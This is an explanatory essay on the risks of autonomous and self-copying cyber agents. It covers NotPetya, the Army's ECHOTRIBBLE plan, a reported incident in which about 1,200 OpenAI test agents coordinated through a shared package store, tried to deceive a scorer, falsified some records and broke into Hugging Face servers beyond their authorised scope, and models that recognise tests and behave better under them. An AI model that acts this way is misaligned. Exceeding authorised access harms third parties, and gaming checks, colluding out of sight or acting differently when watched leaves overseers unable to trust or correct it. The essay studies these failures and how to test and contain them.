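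NotPetya's makers could not order it to stop, and no web address would shut it down. Researchers soon found that a file with a certain name would protect a computer, but someone had to put that file on each computer before NotPetya arrived. The program could cross a company's network in minutes, so the discovery came too late for most victims. It spread through Ukrainian offices to companies based far outside Ukraine, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, and it also hit firms in Russia. A former White House official put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

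NotPetya spread mainly inside the networks it had entered and did not search the whole internet for new victims. It slowed as it ran out of computers it could reach and as companies disconnected their systems. Maersk rebuilt an essential part of its network from a single server in Ghana, which was not infected because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack.

### Why copies make recall harder

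Morris could have stopped one program on one computer by switching the computer off. Once a program copies itself, the commander has to reach every copy, because the few that are missed can do as much harm as if none had been stopped.

If an agent has made 1,000 copies and each has a 99 per cent chance of receiving an order to delete itself, about 10 will survive. If each survivor makes one new copy a day and the new ones do the same, there will be about 1,280 after a week. The commander can repeat the order, which will reach copies that missed it by chance but not those on disconnected networks, which are the most likely to have missed it in the first place.

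Limits on copying help only if they apply to the whole family, meaning the original agent and all its descendants. If each agent may make three copies, the tenth generation could contain 59,049 agents. Expiry dates can fail in the same way. An agent with a 30-day limit may copy itself on day 29, and if each copy gets a new 30 days, the family may never expire. Developers can prevent this by giving every copy the original's expiry date and a share of its remaining copy allowance. A commander who allows 100 copies in total then knows there will be no more than 100, as long as the code that enforces the limit is copied correctly.

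Some copies also end up where orders can't reach them. A company may unknowingly save the agent in a nightly backup and restore it months later. An enemy may capture a copy, remove its timer and release it again, much as others removed WannaCry's kill switch. The original commander can't control that version but may still be blamed for it.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

ECHOTRIBBLE is a US Army Cyber Command plan for AI agents that would move through computer networks, copy themselves, go for long periods without contact, and "neutralise" targets. Sam Biddle reported on it in The Intercept on 19 October 2026, using documents that the Army had circulated to possible contractors. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* gives the project's official name as the Agentic C2 (command and control) Framework Tool. It traces the project to a 16 July notice on SAM.gov,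 the US government's contracting website, which asked companies for white papers.

Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) summarises documents that The Intercept obtained about ECHOTRIBBLE, a project mainly for offensive missions. According to the project's web page, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight" and work in contested, air-gapped and cloud systems. Operators could set some triggers beforehand to determine what the agents attack and where. Neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily, disabling it completely or deleting it. The agents would report to the Army as little as possible, hide the transmissions they had to make, and delete themselves when they had finished.

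In an example from a June slide presentation, someone loads the software onto a laptop. The software finds other devices on the same network, then makes versions of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop computer and a Windows 11 PC.

The project is at an early stage. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, followed its progress through public records. Companies submitted 65 white papers, and five presented their proposals at a virtual event from 6 to 8 October. Assessors then picked one for Army Cyber Command's technology centre and the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a non-profit in Augusta, Georgia, which hasn't named the winner. The non-profit has been the command's partner since 2020, and its mission includes helping the command deliver "cyberspace effects", according to the Georgia Cyber Innovation & Training Center's *Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC)*.

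In the June slides, the prototype was due about 23 November, roughly six months after the start of work. But there was still no contract when the assessors chose the bid in October, so if the winner gets a full six months, the prototype won't be ready until spring 2027. There is no public evidence of a working tool.

#### Deletion after success

Tyugu's agents would delete themselves when they lost contact, whereas ECHOTRIBBLE's would do so when they completed their task. Deletion on completion helps to hide the operation but is a weak safeguard. If the enemy has already removed the target, or the agent can't recognise it, the agent may never complete its task and so may never delete itself. Help Net Security, Bot Mutiny and Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* all describe deletion after the mission, but none mentions deletion after a long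 loss of contact.

A short silence limit would also be impractical for this project. On an air-gapped network, an agent that deleted itself after 100 minutes would rarely reach its target. The Army would have to rely on expiry dates, limits on copying and the preset triggers. Fixed triggers like Stuxnet's are easy to inspect. But the documents also call for "Self-Directed Behavior", and inspecting the triggers may reveal little about the route an agent takes to its target.

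When an agent rarely reports home, it is hard for the commander to know whether any of these limits worked. The agent sends nothing if it has deleted itself, if the defender has removed it, or if it is still running and hiding as instructed. The commander can't tell which has happened unless the agent sends a last message before deleting itself. Deletion also destroys the agent's record of what it did. Having versions for three kinds of device adds to the difficulty, because each needs deletion code that works on its own operating system, and someone has to test them all.

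#### The critics and the Army

The experts whom The Intercept consulted were mostly worried about what the agents would do on the way to their targets. Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, asked whether an agent might pass through an American water utility whose computers the enemy was using, and disable the utility as well. He was also concerned about small businesses and law firms that have no security staff. This objection is serious for an agent out of contact, because nobody could tell it that the computer belonged to a utility.

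David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, called it "incredibly dangerous" to give autonomous AI systems a mandate to neutralise threats, given the known failures of current AI. He pointed out that AI systems have knowingly attacked unintended targets. The Claude incidents support this point, although those models had test prompts and faulty barriers, and an Army agent might have better versions of both. William Marcellino, who studies military AI at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, compared the agents with young Marines. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that armed forces trust a 19-year-old corporal with live ammunition partly because the corporal knows enough about the world to see when an action is a bad idea. He thought publicly available AI lacked this knowledge. A corporal who loses radio contact can use it to decide what to do, but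 an agent has only its training and any limits its developers built in.

The criticism applies to a list of requirements, since there is no finished design to examine. According to Tom's Hardware, the Army sets the project's rules of engagement. It could still require expiry dates, limits on the total number of copies and a last report before deletion, and may already do so in unpublished documents. Biddle himself wrote that the risk would probably depend on whether the Army was able and willing to impose guardrails.

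Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions, including one about how it would prevent accidental damage. A week before The Intercept's report, the command's leader had said all its work with agents had a human in the loop for the time being, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*. A human can stay in the loop on the Army's own networks, but on an air-gapped enemy network that person could approve the launch and not the steps that follow.

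## What happens when many agents act together?

ECHOTRIBBLE's agents would copy themselves from device to device, so whoever launched one could soon be commanding a group. In his 2012 paper for NATO CCD COE, Tyugu expected that armed forces would come to use agents mainly in groups.

### Why commanders want groups

An intruder can hide on any of a brigade's devices, and a group of agents can search many of them at once. The agents can also divide the work, with one watching traffic while another repairs files. If the enemy destroys some agents, the rest can carry on, and the group can work without a central server that could be seized, as Coreflood's was.

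*Ant-Based Cyber Security* describes a defence of this kind. Human administrators guide the system, and lower-level agents do the work people are too slow to do. The agents coordinate through "digital pheromones", markers they leave for one another as ants leave scent trails. Tyugu cited a simulation in which cooperating agents defended effectively against floods of hostile traffic. He thought a "cyber police" of mobile agents was possible in principle, if internet providers cooperated and enemies couldn't access the agents' communications.

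A group can also succeed where a single agent almost certainly would not. If each of n agents has a chance p of finding a way into a network, then:

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent with a one in 1,000 chance of success is hardly worth launching, but if 1,200 are launched, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. Likewise, if each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of leaving its authorised scope, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one of the 1,200 will do so. Both figures assume that the agents succeed or fail independently. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which makes it less likely that at least one will fail but more likely that many will fail together. If the agents can exchange messages, they can also all use what one of them discovers.

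To gain these advantages, the commander gives up some decisions. Tyugu expected agents to negotiate a complex joint behaviour based on the commander's general goals. The commander might never learn which agents had agreed to do what.

Overseers also have far more to watch. A group of n agents has n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 possible pairs, so 10 agents have 45 pairs and 1,200 agents have 719,400. The number of possible situations grows even faster. If each agent can be in any of 20 relevant states, such as "waiting" or "copying files", then 10 agents have 20¹⁰ joint states, or about 10 trillion. A program that checked a million of these every second would need about four months to get through them all.

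Both figures overstate the practical problem, because most pairs may never communicate and many joint states are harmless. If all the agents use one message board, a commander who knows about it has only one place to watch. But someone still has to understand the messages, and agents may write in a shorthand that people find very hard to follow.

### Tyugu's unwanted coalition

Tyugu thought agents with too much autonomy might form unwanted coalitions, cooperating without any commander's order. People could then observe only part of the agents' communication. He compared the constraints he recommended to the laws the novelist Isaac Asimov invented to stop robots from harming people. But he saw no absolute guarantee against a team of agents misunderstanding a situation or doing unintended harm.

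He illustrated the danger with a story in which botnets have become armies of fairly intelligent programs by 2030. Defenders build groups of agents too, which have the advantage of good communications, while the attacking agents have to hide. To improve their defences further, people give the agents more autonomy and let them set new goals. This is convenient for users, who become less careful about security.

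By 2045 the agents have desires of their own and something like emotions, and they start a conflict without any human order. The defending agents' country is immediately clear. The attackers seem to come from several countries, as though they had formed a coalition, and establishing what happened takes a lot of diplomacy.

Tyugu gave reasons for some of these steps. Agents that negotiate leave their commander with less control over each one, and people would plausibly keep granting more autonomy to defences that worked. He only imagined the rest, without explaining how agents from rival countries would find each other, why they would cooperate, or how their desires would come to differ from their commanders' aims. He described such scenarios as possible but not very probable.

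He also saw no sign in 2012 that software would learn to understand the world in general without people teaching it. That judgement has not held up well, because language models learn mostly from text that nobody has labelled.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents formed a coalition that nobody had ordered, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the intrusion on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies the risks of AI.

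#### Tasks that nobody could solve

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each of the test's 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string of characters. The test's designers had not meant to include impossible tasks, but they estimate that in 30 to 40 per cent of them the flaw can't be used to get the string. OpenAI found 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

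OpenAI had switched off the models' cyber filters, as AISI did in its own July tests. Each agent ran in its own sandbox and was supposed to have no contact with the other agents or the open internet. But the agents could all fetch software packages from the same internal store, and they discovered they could leave messages there.

There had been warnings for two months. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note in the store asking for a missing file, and other agents soon found it and added their own. An internal team saw some of this activity around 26 May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to agents using the store as a message board and decided that the test could continue.

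On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the store. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, and OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling incidents did not yet understand why the message board mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, with tens of thousands of agents.

#### A message board for 1,200 agents

Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in the store. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

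The agents set up personal mailboxes, gave one another assignments, and used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other's work. One agent became an organiser without being appointed, and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it. Agents also persuaded others to take part in experiments that might help the group but would ruin the participants' own chances of passing the test.

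Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without solving the tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check the records of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have submitted the strings and passed. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. Tyugu had warned that a team of agents might misunderstand its situation, and in this case the agents spread the mistake by sharing information.

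#### Why about 700 agents joined the attack

The agents looked for clues about the scorer in Hugging Face's systems. On 10 July one of them found working log-in details that others had left exposed online, and early the next day the agents began extracting private data. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during this period quickly joined in, and about 700 took part altogether.

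By 13 July the agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They had gone from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of computers in less than 13 hours.

Many agents knew that this was outside their authorised scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found that such doubts very rarely changed what the agents did, though one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

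The investigators had a language model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as trying to help other agents. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer, whereas OpenAI wrote that the agents were looking for solutions. The two explanations overlap, because the same files could have served both purposes. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

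#### How people found out

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own network. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face log-in details among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July. The companies had made the connection 12 days after the first message on the main board and a week after the attack ended.

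Most of the agents had already stopped by the time Hugging Face shut them out. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many stopped at once, including important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended them but don't know why. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so it can't have stopped them in response to it.

The coalition's work also remained usable after its members had stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July, agents running a different model found secret keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to create a new administrator log-in. Stopping every agent in a group may therefore not be enough if later agents can read what the group wrote.

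The outside investigation had serious limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove confidential details from the report. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the roughly 1,300 transcripts because most were extremely long. That model was one of the two in the attack, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified the record of an action in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently as small tests. The number of messages and the main dates come from stored data and several organisations' records, so they are much more certain than the agents' motives.

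### How well Tyugu's prediction fits

| Tyugu's prediction | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|
| Agents negotiate and divide up the work | They did, with an organiser that nobody had appointed |
| People can observe only part of the communication | OpenAI could read most of the messages afterwards, but its incident leaders did not grasp what was happening at the time |
| Agents pursue desires of their own | They wanted to pass a test that people had set them |
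| Agents from several countries join forces | One company ran all the agents, on two of its own models |
| The victim cannot easily tell who is attacking | Hugging Face did not know for a week after it shut the agents out |

The agents needed only a shared problem, a place to leave messages and a habit of cooperating to form the coalition, without any of the more exotic parts of Tyugu's story. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they kept this habit where the tool was switched off. During one of the training runs behind the main model, serious cases of unauthorised communication became much more frequent. An armed force that trains its agents to cooperate could expect the same side effect.

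Cooperation between rival states' agents is a much bigger step. OpenAI's agents were nearly all copies of the same model, worked on similar tasks and had the same scorer to fool. Agents from two hostile countries would have different orders and good reason to distrust each other's messages. The intrusion therefore makes an unwanted coalition within one force much more plausible, but it provides little evidence about Tyugu's international one.

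The test conditions also made the attack more likely. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym tests with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, according to its own preliminary results. An armed force could give its agents similar instructions about scope, but it could hardly keep filters that block cyber attacks, because it would have built the agents to carry them out.

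The Hugging Face incident is one of many known cases of agent misbehaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of others across the major AI companies. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. None of the other known cases approached the scale of the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI calls the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

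### When agents fight other agents

Hugging Face responded to the intrusion by shutting the agents out. If it had used software that automatically struck back, and OpenAI's agents had treated the counterattack as a new obstacle, the two sides could have escalated the conflict before anyone at either company understood it.

Suppose two opposing agents, Red and Blue, each respond in proportion to the other's last action. Red's response is a times as strong as Blue's action, and Blue's is b times as strong as Red's. After m rounds:

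strength of the exchange = starting strength × (a × b)ᵐ

After 20 rounds, the exchange is 38 times as strong as it was at the start if a × b is 1.2, and about 1 per cent as strong if a × b is 0.8. At five seconds a round, that takes less than two minutes. Real attacks don't have a single measurable strength, but the formula shows that an exchange can escalate even if one side always responds slightly less strongly than the other.

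In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove up the price of a biology book on Amazon. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the competitor's, and the competitor's program set its own at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round multiplied the price by roughly 1.268, and it passed $23 million before somebody intervened. The escalation continued because nobody was checking the result. It didn't depend on speed, since the programs changed their prices only about once a day.

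Speed leaves people less time to intervene. Caton warns in *Complexity and Emergence* that attacks can take place in nanoseconds, and that automated attacks and responses may be beyond human perception and intervention. This is true of single steps inside a computer but misleading for a whole operation. A message takes tens of milliseconds to cross the Atlantic, and OpenAI's agents needed hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems. People would have had time to stop the agents if they had known what to look for.

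There is no public case of two states' agents escalating a conflict by themselves. The nearest experiment was the Cyber Grand Challenge, but its organisers kept the seven competing systems on a closed network and set fixed rules, so attacks could not spread to anyone else.

The July messages contain smaller warning signs. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Another accidentally posted under a fellow agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. A third found its files changed and suspected a reckless or malicious agent. These agents were on the same side, and opposing agents would have even more reason to treat an accident as an attack.

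Sceptics reply that cyber conflicts between states have rarely escalated. The foreword to the 2012 NATO CCD COE volume warned that exchanges of attacks and counter-attacks could well lead to local or even global "conflagrations". Fourteen years later, none has happened. The political scientists Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argued in 2019 that cyber operations are poor tools for escalation. A state can't simply launch a stronger attack, because stronger attacks usually need access prepared in advance, and their effects are uncertain.

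This record is reassuring about people, since they made most of the important decisions in those conflicts, but it is weaker evidence about agents that respond without waiting for a person. The need for prepared access is also less of an obstacle than in 2019, since OpenAI's agents found new weaknesses as they went along. But an agent still has to find a weakness before it can retaliate, which may take hours, so an exchange is unlikely to escalate out of control within seconds unless both sides have prepared their attacks in advance.

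Financial markets use automatic pauses to deal with the same problem. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. A five-second halt in one major futures market helped to stop the fall. An exchange can pause every trader at once, but no equivalent body can pause the agents of two hostile states. Each state can pause only its own, and may fear that the other side will carry on.

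A state can still keep its own defences from adding to the exchange by letting them act automatically only on its own network, much as the NATO group proposed for destructive actions. In the formula, b then becomes zero, because Blue's actions don't reach Red. The attackers can try again from outside, but the defender avoids hitting the wrong target. In July, the agents launched much of their attack from a computer they had broken into, which a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company. An automatic counterattack would probably have struck that customer. Hugging Face instead cancelled the stolen log-in details and asked Modal to shut the agents out.

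## Can an agent be shown to be safe before it is released?

Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents after they had broken in, but it would be far better to know before release that an agent won't break in. Engineers can sometimes establish this through formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. In a 2012 paper for NATO CCD COE, Tyugu called it "practically impossible" to verify the safety of intelligent cyber weapons this way. He offered no proof or worked example, so the best way to judge his claim is to look at what verification requires.

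The paper refers to safety "for their users", meaning the side that launches the weapon. This leaves out bystanders, whose safety is at least as hard to prove. AFP's *Cyber experts warn of 'intelligent weapons'* quotes Tyugu at the conference as saying "by their users", which would make it a claim about who does the checking.

### What a proof needs

A proof needs a model of the program (P), a model of its environment (E) and a precise property (φ). Computer scientists write the result like this:

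P ∥ E ⊨ φ

It means that φ is true in every possible run of P, as long as the surroundings behave as E describes. A proof of this is much stronger than a test, because it covers runs that nobody thought to try. But if the real surroundings differ from E, the proof does not guarantee that φ is true.

Suppose a separate program at the dockyard lets an agent act only on PLAN-07 and PLAN-12, and only until 16:00. This program would be easy to verify. P is a few lines of code, and E is the condition that every action passes through the program and that the program's clock is right. The property is that no action reaches any other computer or happens after 16:00.

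Engineers have verified much larger programs. In 2009 an Australian team completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The code had about 8,700 lines, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. Researchers have also verified neural networks to some extent. In 2017 a team at Stanford University proved several properties of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and took five numbers as input, including the distance to the other aircraft.

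A language-model agent in an unknown network is a far harder case. Its developers have an exact description of the model, but it consists of billions of numbers, and no current method can work through all the text the model might receive. Alan Turing's work in 1936 also implies that no possible method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever take a given step. That doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program, so it isn't enough to establish Tyugu's claim.

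The bigger obstacle is the missing model of the environment. Even a very small network can be in an enormous number of states. Lukáš, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, estimated the number for a simulated company network with 11 hosts. Each host could be unknown to the attacker, known, or under the attacker's control. Another 42 facts, such as whether the attacker had found a particular service, could be true or false:

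3¹¹ × 2⁴² ≈ 7.8 × 10¹⁷

Verification tools can often handle that many states by reasoning about huge groups of them at once, but they need to know how each action changes the network. Nobody has that information for an enemy's network, and defenders rarely have all of it for their own. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 25 specialists, notes that the complete state of a network is almost never known.

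Often there is also no precisely stated property to prove. The rule "Never disconnect a crane computer" is precise enough for a proof if someone keeps a list of the crane computers, but nobody has turned "Do no disproportionate harm to civilians" into a condition that software can check.

Tyugu was therefore right about an agent that makes its own plans in an unknown network, but the agent's intelligence is only part of the reason. The tool at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that would have cut off a whole building was very simple, but its developers could have proved it safe only with a network model that included switches no longer accepting instructions.

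### Proving a barrier instead

A barrier limits what an agent can do, whatever it plans. It might restrict the agent's network access, the credentials (passwords and keys) it can use, or how long it runs. A proof about a barrier can assume that the agent may request anything. Developers can therefore switch to a more capable model without redoing the proof.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency tested this idea on an unmanned helicopter. Engineers ran the helicopter's software on top of seL4 and gave professional hackers control of the camera software. The hackers could not reach the flight controls from there, even though nobody had proved anything about the camera software.

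A correct proof can still be useless if it covers the wrong property. OpenAI might well have been able to prove that no agent's sandbox could connect directly to another, but the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion communicated through the shared software store. A proof remains valid as agents become more capable, but they are more likely to find routes it doesn't cover.

Barriers are much easier to build and check at home than on an adversary's machines:

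| Barrier | At home | On an adversary's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | A firewall on separate equipment blocks every address that isn't on a list | The agent uses the adversary's connections, which its commander can't filter |
| Credentials | Administrators give the agent one account and can cancel it | The agent may find other people's passwords |
| Running time | A separate machine cuts the agent off at the deadline | The timer runs on the same computer as the agent, and the adversary can change the clock |

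At home, staff can also inspect the barrier, attack it themselves and repeat the checks after every change.

One kind of barrier still works after release. Gauss, a spying program that researchers discovered in 2012, had an encrypted part that would unlock only on a computer with a particular configuration. This kept that part from running on the wrong machine by accident. But such a lock controls only where the software starts, so it can't stop a planning agent from later moving to the wrong computer.

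Tyugu thought it would be impossible to verify even that agents kept to strict constraints. He gave no separate argument for this, but his reasons were probably ones he gave elsewhere in the paper: designers may not know the agent's surroundings, nobody can foresee every way its priorities might combine, and agents in a group have too many joint states to check. These are good reasons to doubt a constraint that the agent has to interpret, such as one of Asimov's laws, but much weaker reasons to doubt a barrier that compares an address with a list.

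A barrier could partly enforce the NATO group's rule that an agent may take destructive actions only on its own computer. It could check which computer the agent is acting on, but someone still has to decide which actions count as destructive. Kott and colleagues give deleting and quarantining software as examples. They don't list pausing a program, but pausing one on a moving vehicle could do just as much damage.

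### What clean test runs can show

Developers have to test whatever they can't prove. Suppose an agent violates its limits in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no violations in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean test, testers usually set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an agent completes 300 test runs without a violation, the upper 95 per cent bound on its violation rate is about 1 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of 300 clean runs would have been less than 5 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 runs can't show that. At a rate of 1 per cent, 700 runs in the field would contain about seven violations.

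Lower bounds take a lot of testing. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, needed two and a half hours for each run, including half an hour for the network to settle. At that pace, a single range would take this long:

| Clean runs | Upper 95 per cent bound | Violations in 700 field runs at that rate | Time on one range |
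|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 7 | 31 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.7 | 10 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.07 | 8.6 years |

Developers can shorten testing by running many cyber ranges at once. But if one of 300 runs contains a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate rises from 1 to about 1.6 per cent. If the developers then retrain the agent to fix the fault, they should start counting again, because the earlier clean runs were of a different agent.

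Retraining can change an agent's performance a great deal. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) trained a published defensive agent three more times, using a lightly repaired version of its original procedure. One of the new agents matched the original's score, while the worst lost about 65 per cent more points in the same exercise.

Some serious failures are so rare that a test of ordinary size would probably miss them. Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real organisations in six of 141,006 runs. A test of 300 such runs would have had about a 1.3 per cent chance of including a break-in.

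The calculation also assumes that the agent will meet the same mix of situations in the field as in the test, but an enemy can deliberately change that mix. If one input in 10,000 makes the agent attack the wrong computer, an enemy who discovers that input can use it every time.

### When the network changes

Most evidence about trained defensive agents comes from simulators, because it would be dangerous to let an agent learn from its mistakes on a working network. These agents learn by trial and error to maximise a score, a method called reinforcement learning. Rice and colleagues know of no organisation that uses a defender trained this way on a working network.

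The best-known tests are the CAGE challenges, public contests organised by Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. In the fourth challenge, five defensive agents protect a simulated network while a scripted attacker spreads through it and simulated staff try to work.

Trained agents can fail after changes that a human defender would hardly notice. In *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025) report that a defending agent trained on the second challenge did worse when the same computers were listed in a different order. Lukáš and colleagues changed only the addresses in a network, which broke attacking agents that relied on particular addresses. Language-model agents succeeded most often on the new addresses, but they sometimes got stuck repeating invalid actions.

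Many trained defensive agents can't run on a network of a different size from the one they trained on. Dudman and Bull (2025) explain in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* that a typical agent has a fixed set of inputs and outputs for the computers in its simulator. If someone adds a computer, developers have to rebuild and retrain the agent. Their design condenses any network into 70 numbers, and the agent chooses among general actions such as re-imaging the most compromised host. This removes the size limit, but an agent trained in an unrealistic simulator will still learn the wrong behaviour.

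A new attacker can also make a test score misleading. Rice and colleagues adjusted the scripted attacker in the fourth challenge so that it took control of computers faster and spent more of its time doing damage. The two leading defenders each lost about six times as many points as before. Any defender would have lost more points to this more harmful attacker, so not all of the increase reflects poor adaptation. But a commander who had seen only the original scores would have greatly underestimated the losses.

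A defender's score can change even when its actions on the network do not. The simulator ignores any order sent to an agent that is still busy, but it deducts a point if the order was to restore a computer. One of the leading defenders normally checks whether its agents are busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off this check, the defender lost another 146 points, more than doubling its losses, although its actions on the network stayed the same.

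Moving an agent to another simulator is a harder test. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained an attacking agent that won 99.1 per cent of its games in one simulator. They then translated between that simulator's inputs and actions and those of a second simulator, where the agent won 47.4 per cent of its games, still far more than the 0.2 per cent won by random play. But another version of the agent, which had won only 60.5 per cent of its games in the first simulator, did almost as well in the second, winning 45.2 per cent. Saika and colleagues also point out that the field has no agreed measure of how faithful a simulator is, so a commander can't know how far to discount a good result.

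Nyberg and colleagues went a step further and moved their defenders from a simulator to 37 virtual machines on a range that belongs to the Swedish Defence Research Agency. An automated attacker tried to take over the machines, and the defenders could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network. Nyberg and colleagues added up the cost of the attack and of the disruption the defender caused. The table shows average costs over two hours, so lower numbers are better:

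| Defender | Focused attack, no users | Focused attack, with users | Wide-ranging attack, no users | Wide-ranging attack, with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,904 | 2,883 | 11,020 | 10,875 |
| Simple rules | 4,721 | 9,525 | 11,586 | 12,157 |
| Trained without false alarms | 6,307 | 13,205 | 12,422 | 14,270 |
| Trained with false alarms | 3,214 | 5,812 | 7,779 | 8,597 |
| People | not tested | 2,956 | not tested | 2,875 |

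Every automated defender did worse against the focused attack than no defence at all, mostly because it shut down or isolated too many machines. Simulated users made this much worse by setting off false alarms as they worked. The best trained defender had learned with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, but the rate on the range was 1.7 per cent without users and 3.3 per cent with them.

The human operators did far better than the trained agents, though only five people took part. Removing some computers from the network made no significant difference to any defender's performance, but the three that could be removed weren't on the focused attacker's route. Nyberg and colleagues saw promise in the trained agents but considered them far from practical use.

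### Models that recognise tests

A test can match field conditions perfectly and still mislead if the agent recognises it as a test and behaves differently. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, reported on an experimental training run. During the run, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. They also found that models took fewer covert actions, such as withholding information from users, when the models believed they were being tested.

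A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let r be the share of test runs that the agent recognises. Suppose it behaves perfectly in those and violates its limits in a fraction p of all other runs, including those in the field. Testers will then observe a violation rate of:

p × (1 − r)

If r is 20.6 per cent, a true failure rate of 1 per cent will look like 0.8 per cent, which would hardly affect a decision. If r is 99 per cent, the same agent will appear to fail once in 10,000 runs, and 97 out of 100 tests of 300 runs each will show no failures, so a clean result is almost no evidence that the agent is safe. Written reasoning gives only a minimum for r, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

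Later findings suggest that the problem is growing. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more often when researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising tests. In February 2026, Apollo Research found so many remarks about testing in Claude Opus 4.6's output that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

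Researchers are looking for ways round this. In October 2025 Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to write its code differently when it recognised a test. They then altered the model's internal activity so that it wrote as it would in normal use, despite clear signs of a test. This is encouraging, but they had planted the behaviour themselves and knew what to look for. A commander would need the method to reveal behaviour that nobody knew about.

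Attacking agents may become especially good at recognising tests, since the skill they need to spot a decoy network would also help them recognise a test range.

### What a release decision can rest on

Suppose the dockyard is deciding whether to release its defensive agent. The staff first write limits that software can check: which computers the agent may disconnect, how many at once, and until when. A separate program enforces these limits, and the staff test it as thoroughly as they can, including by trying to bypass it.

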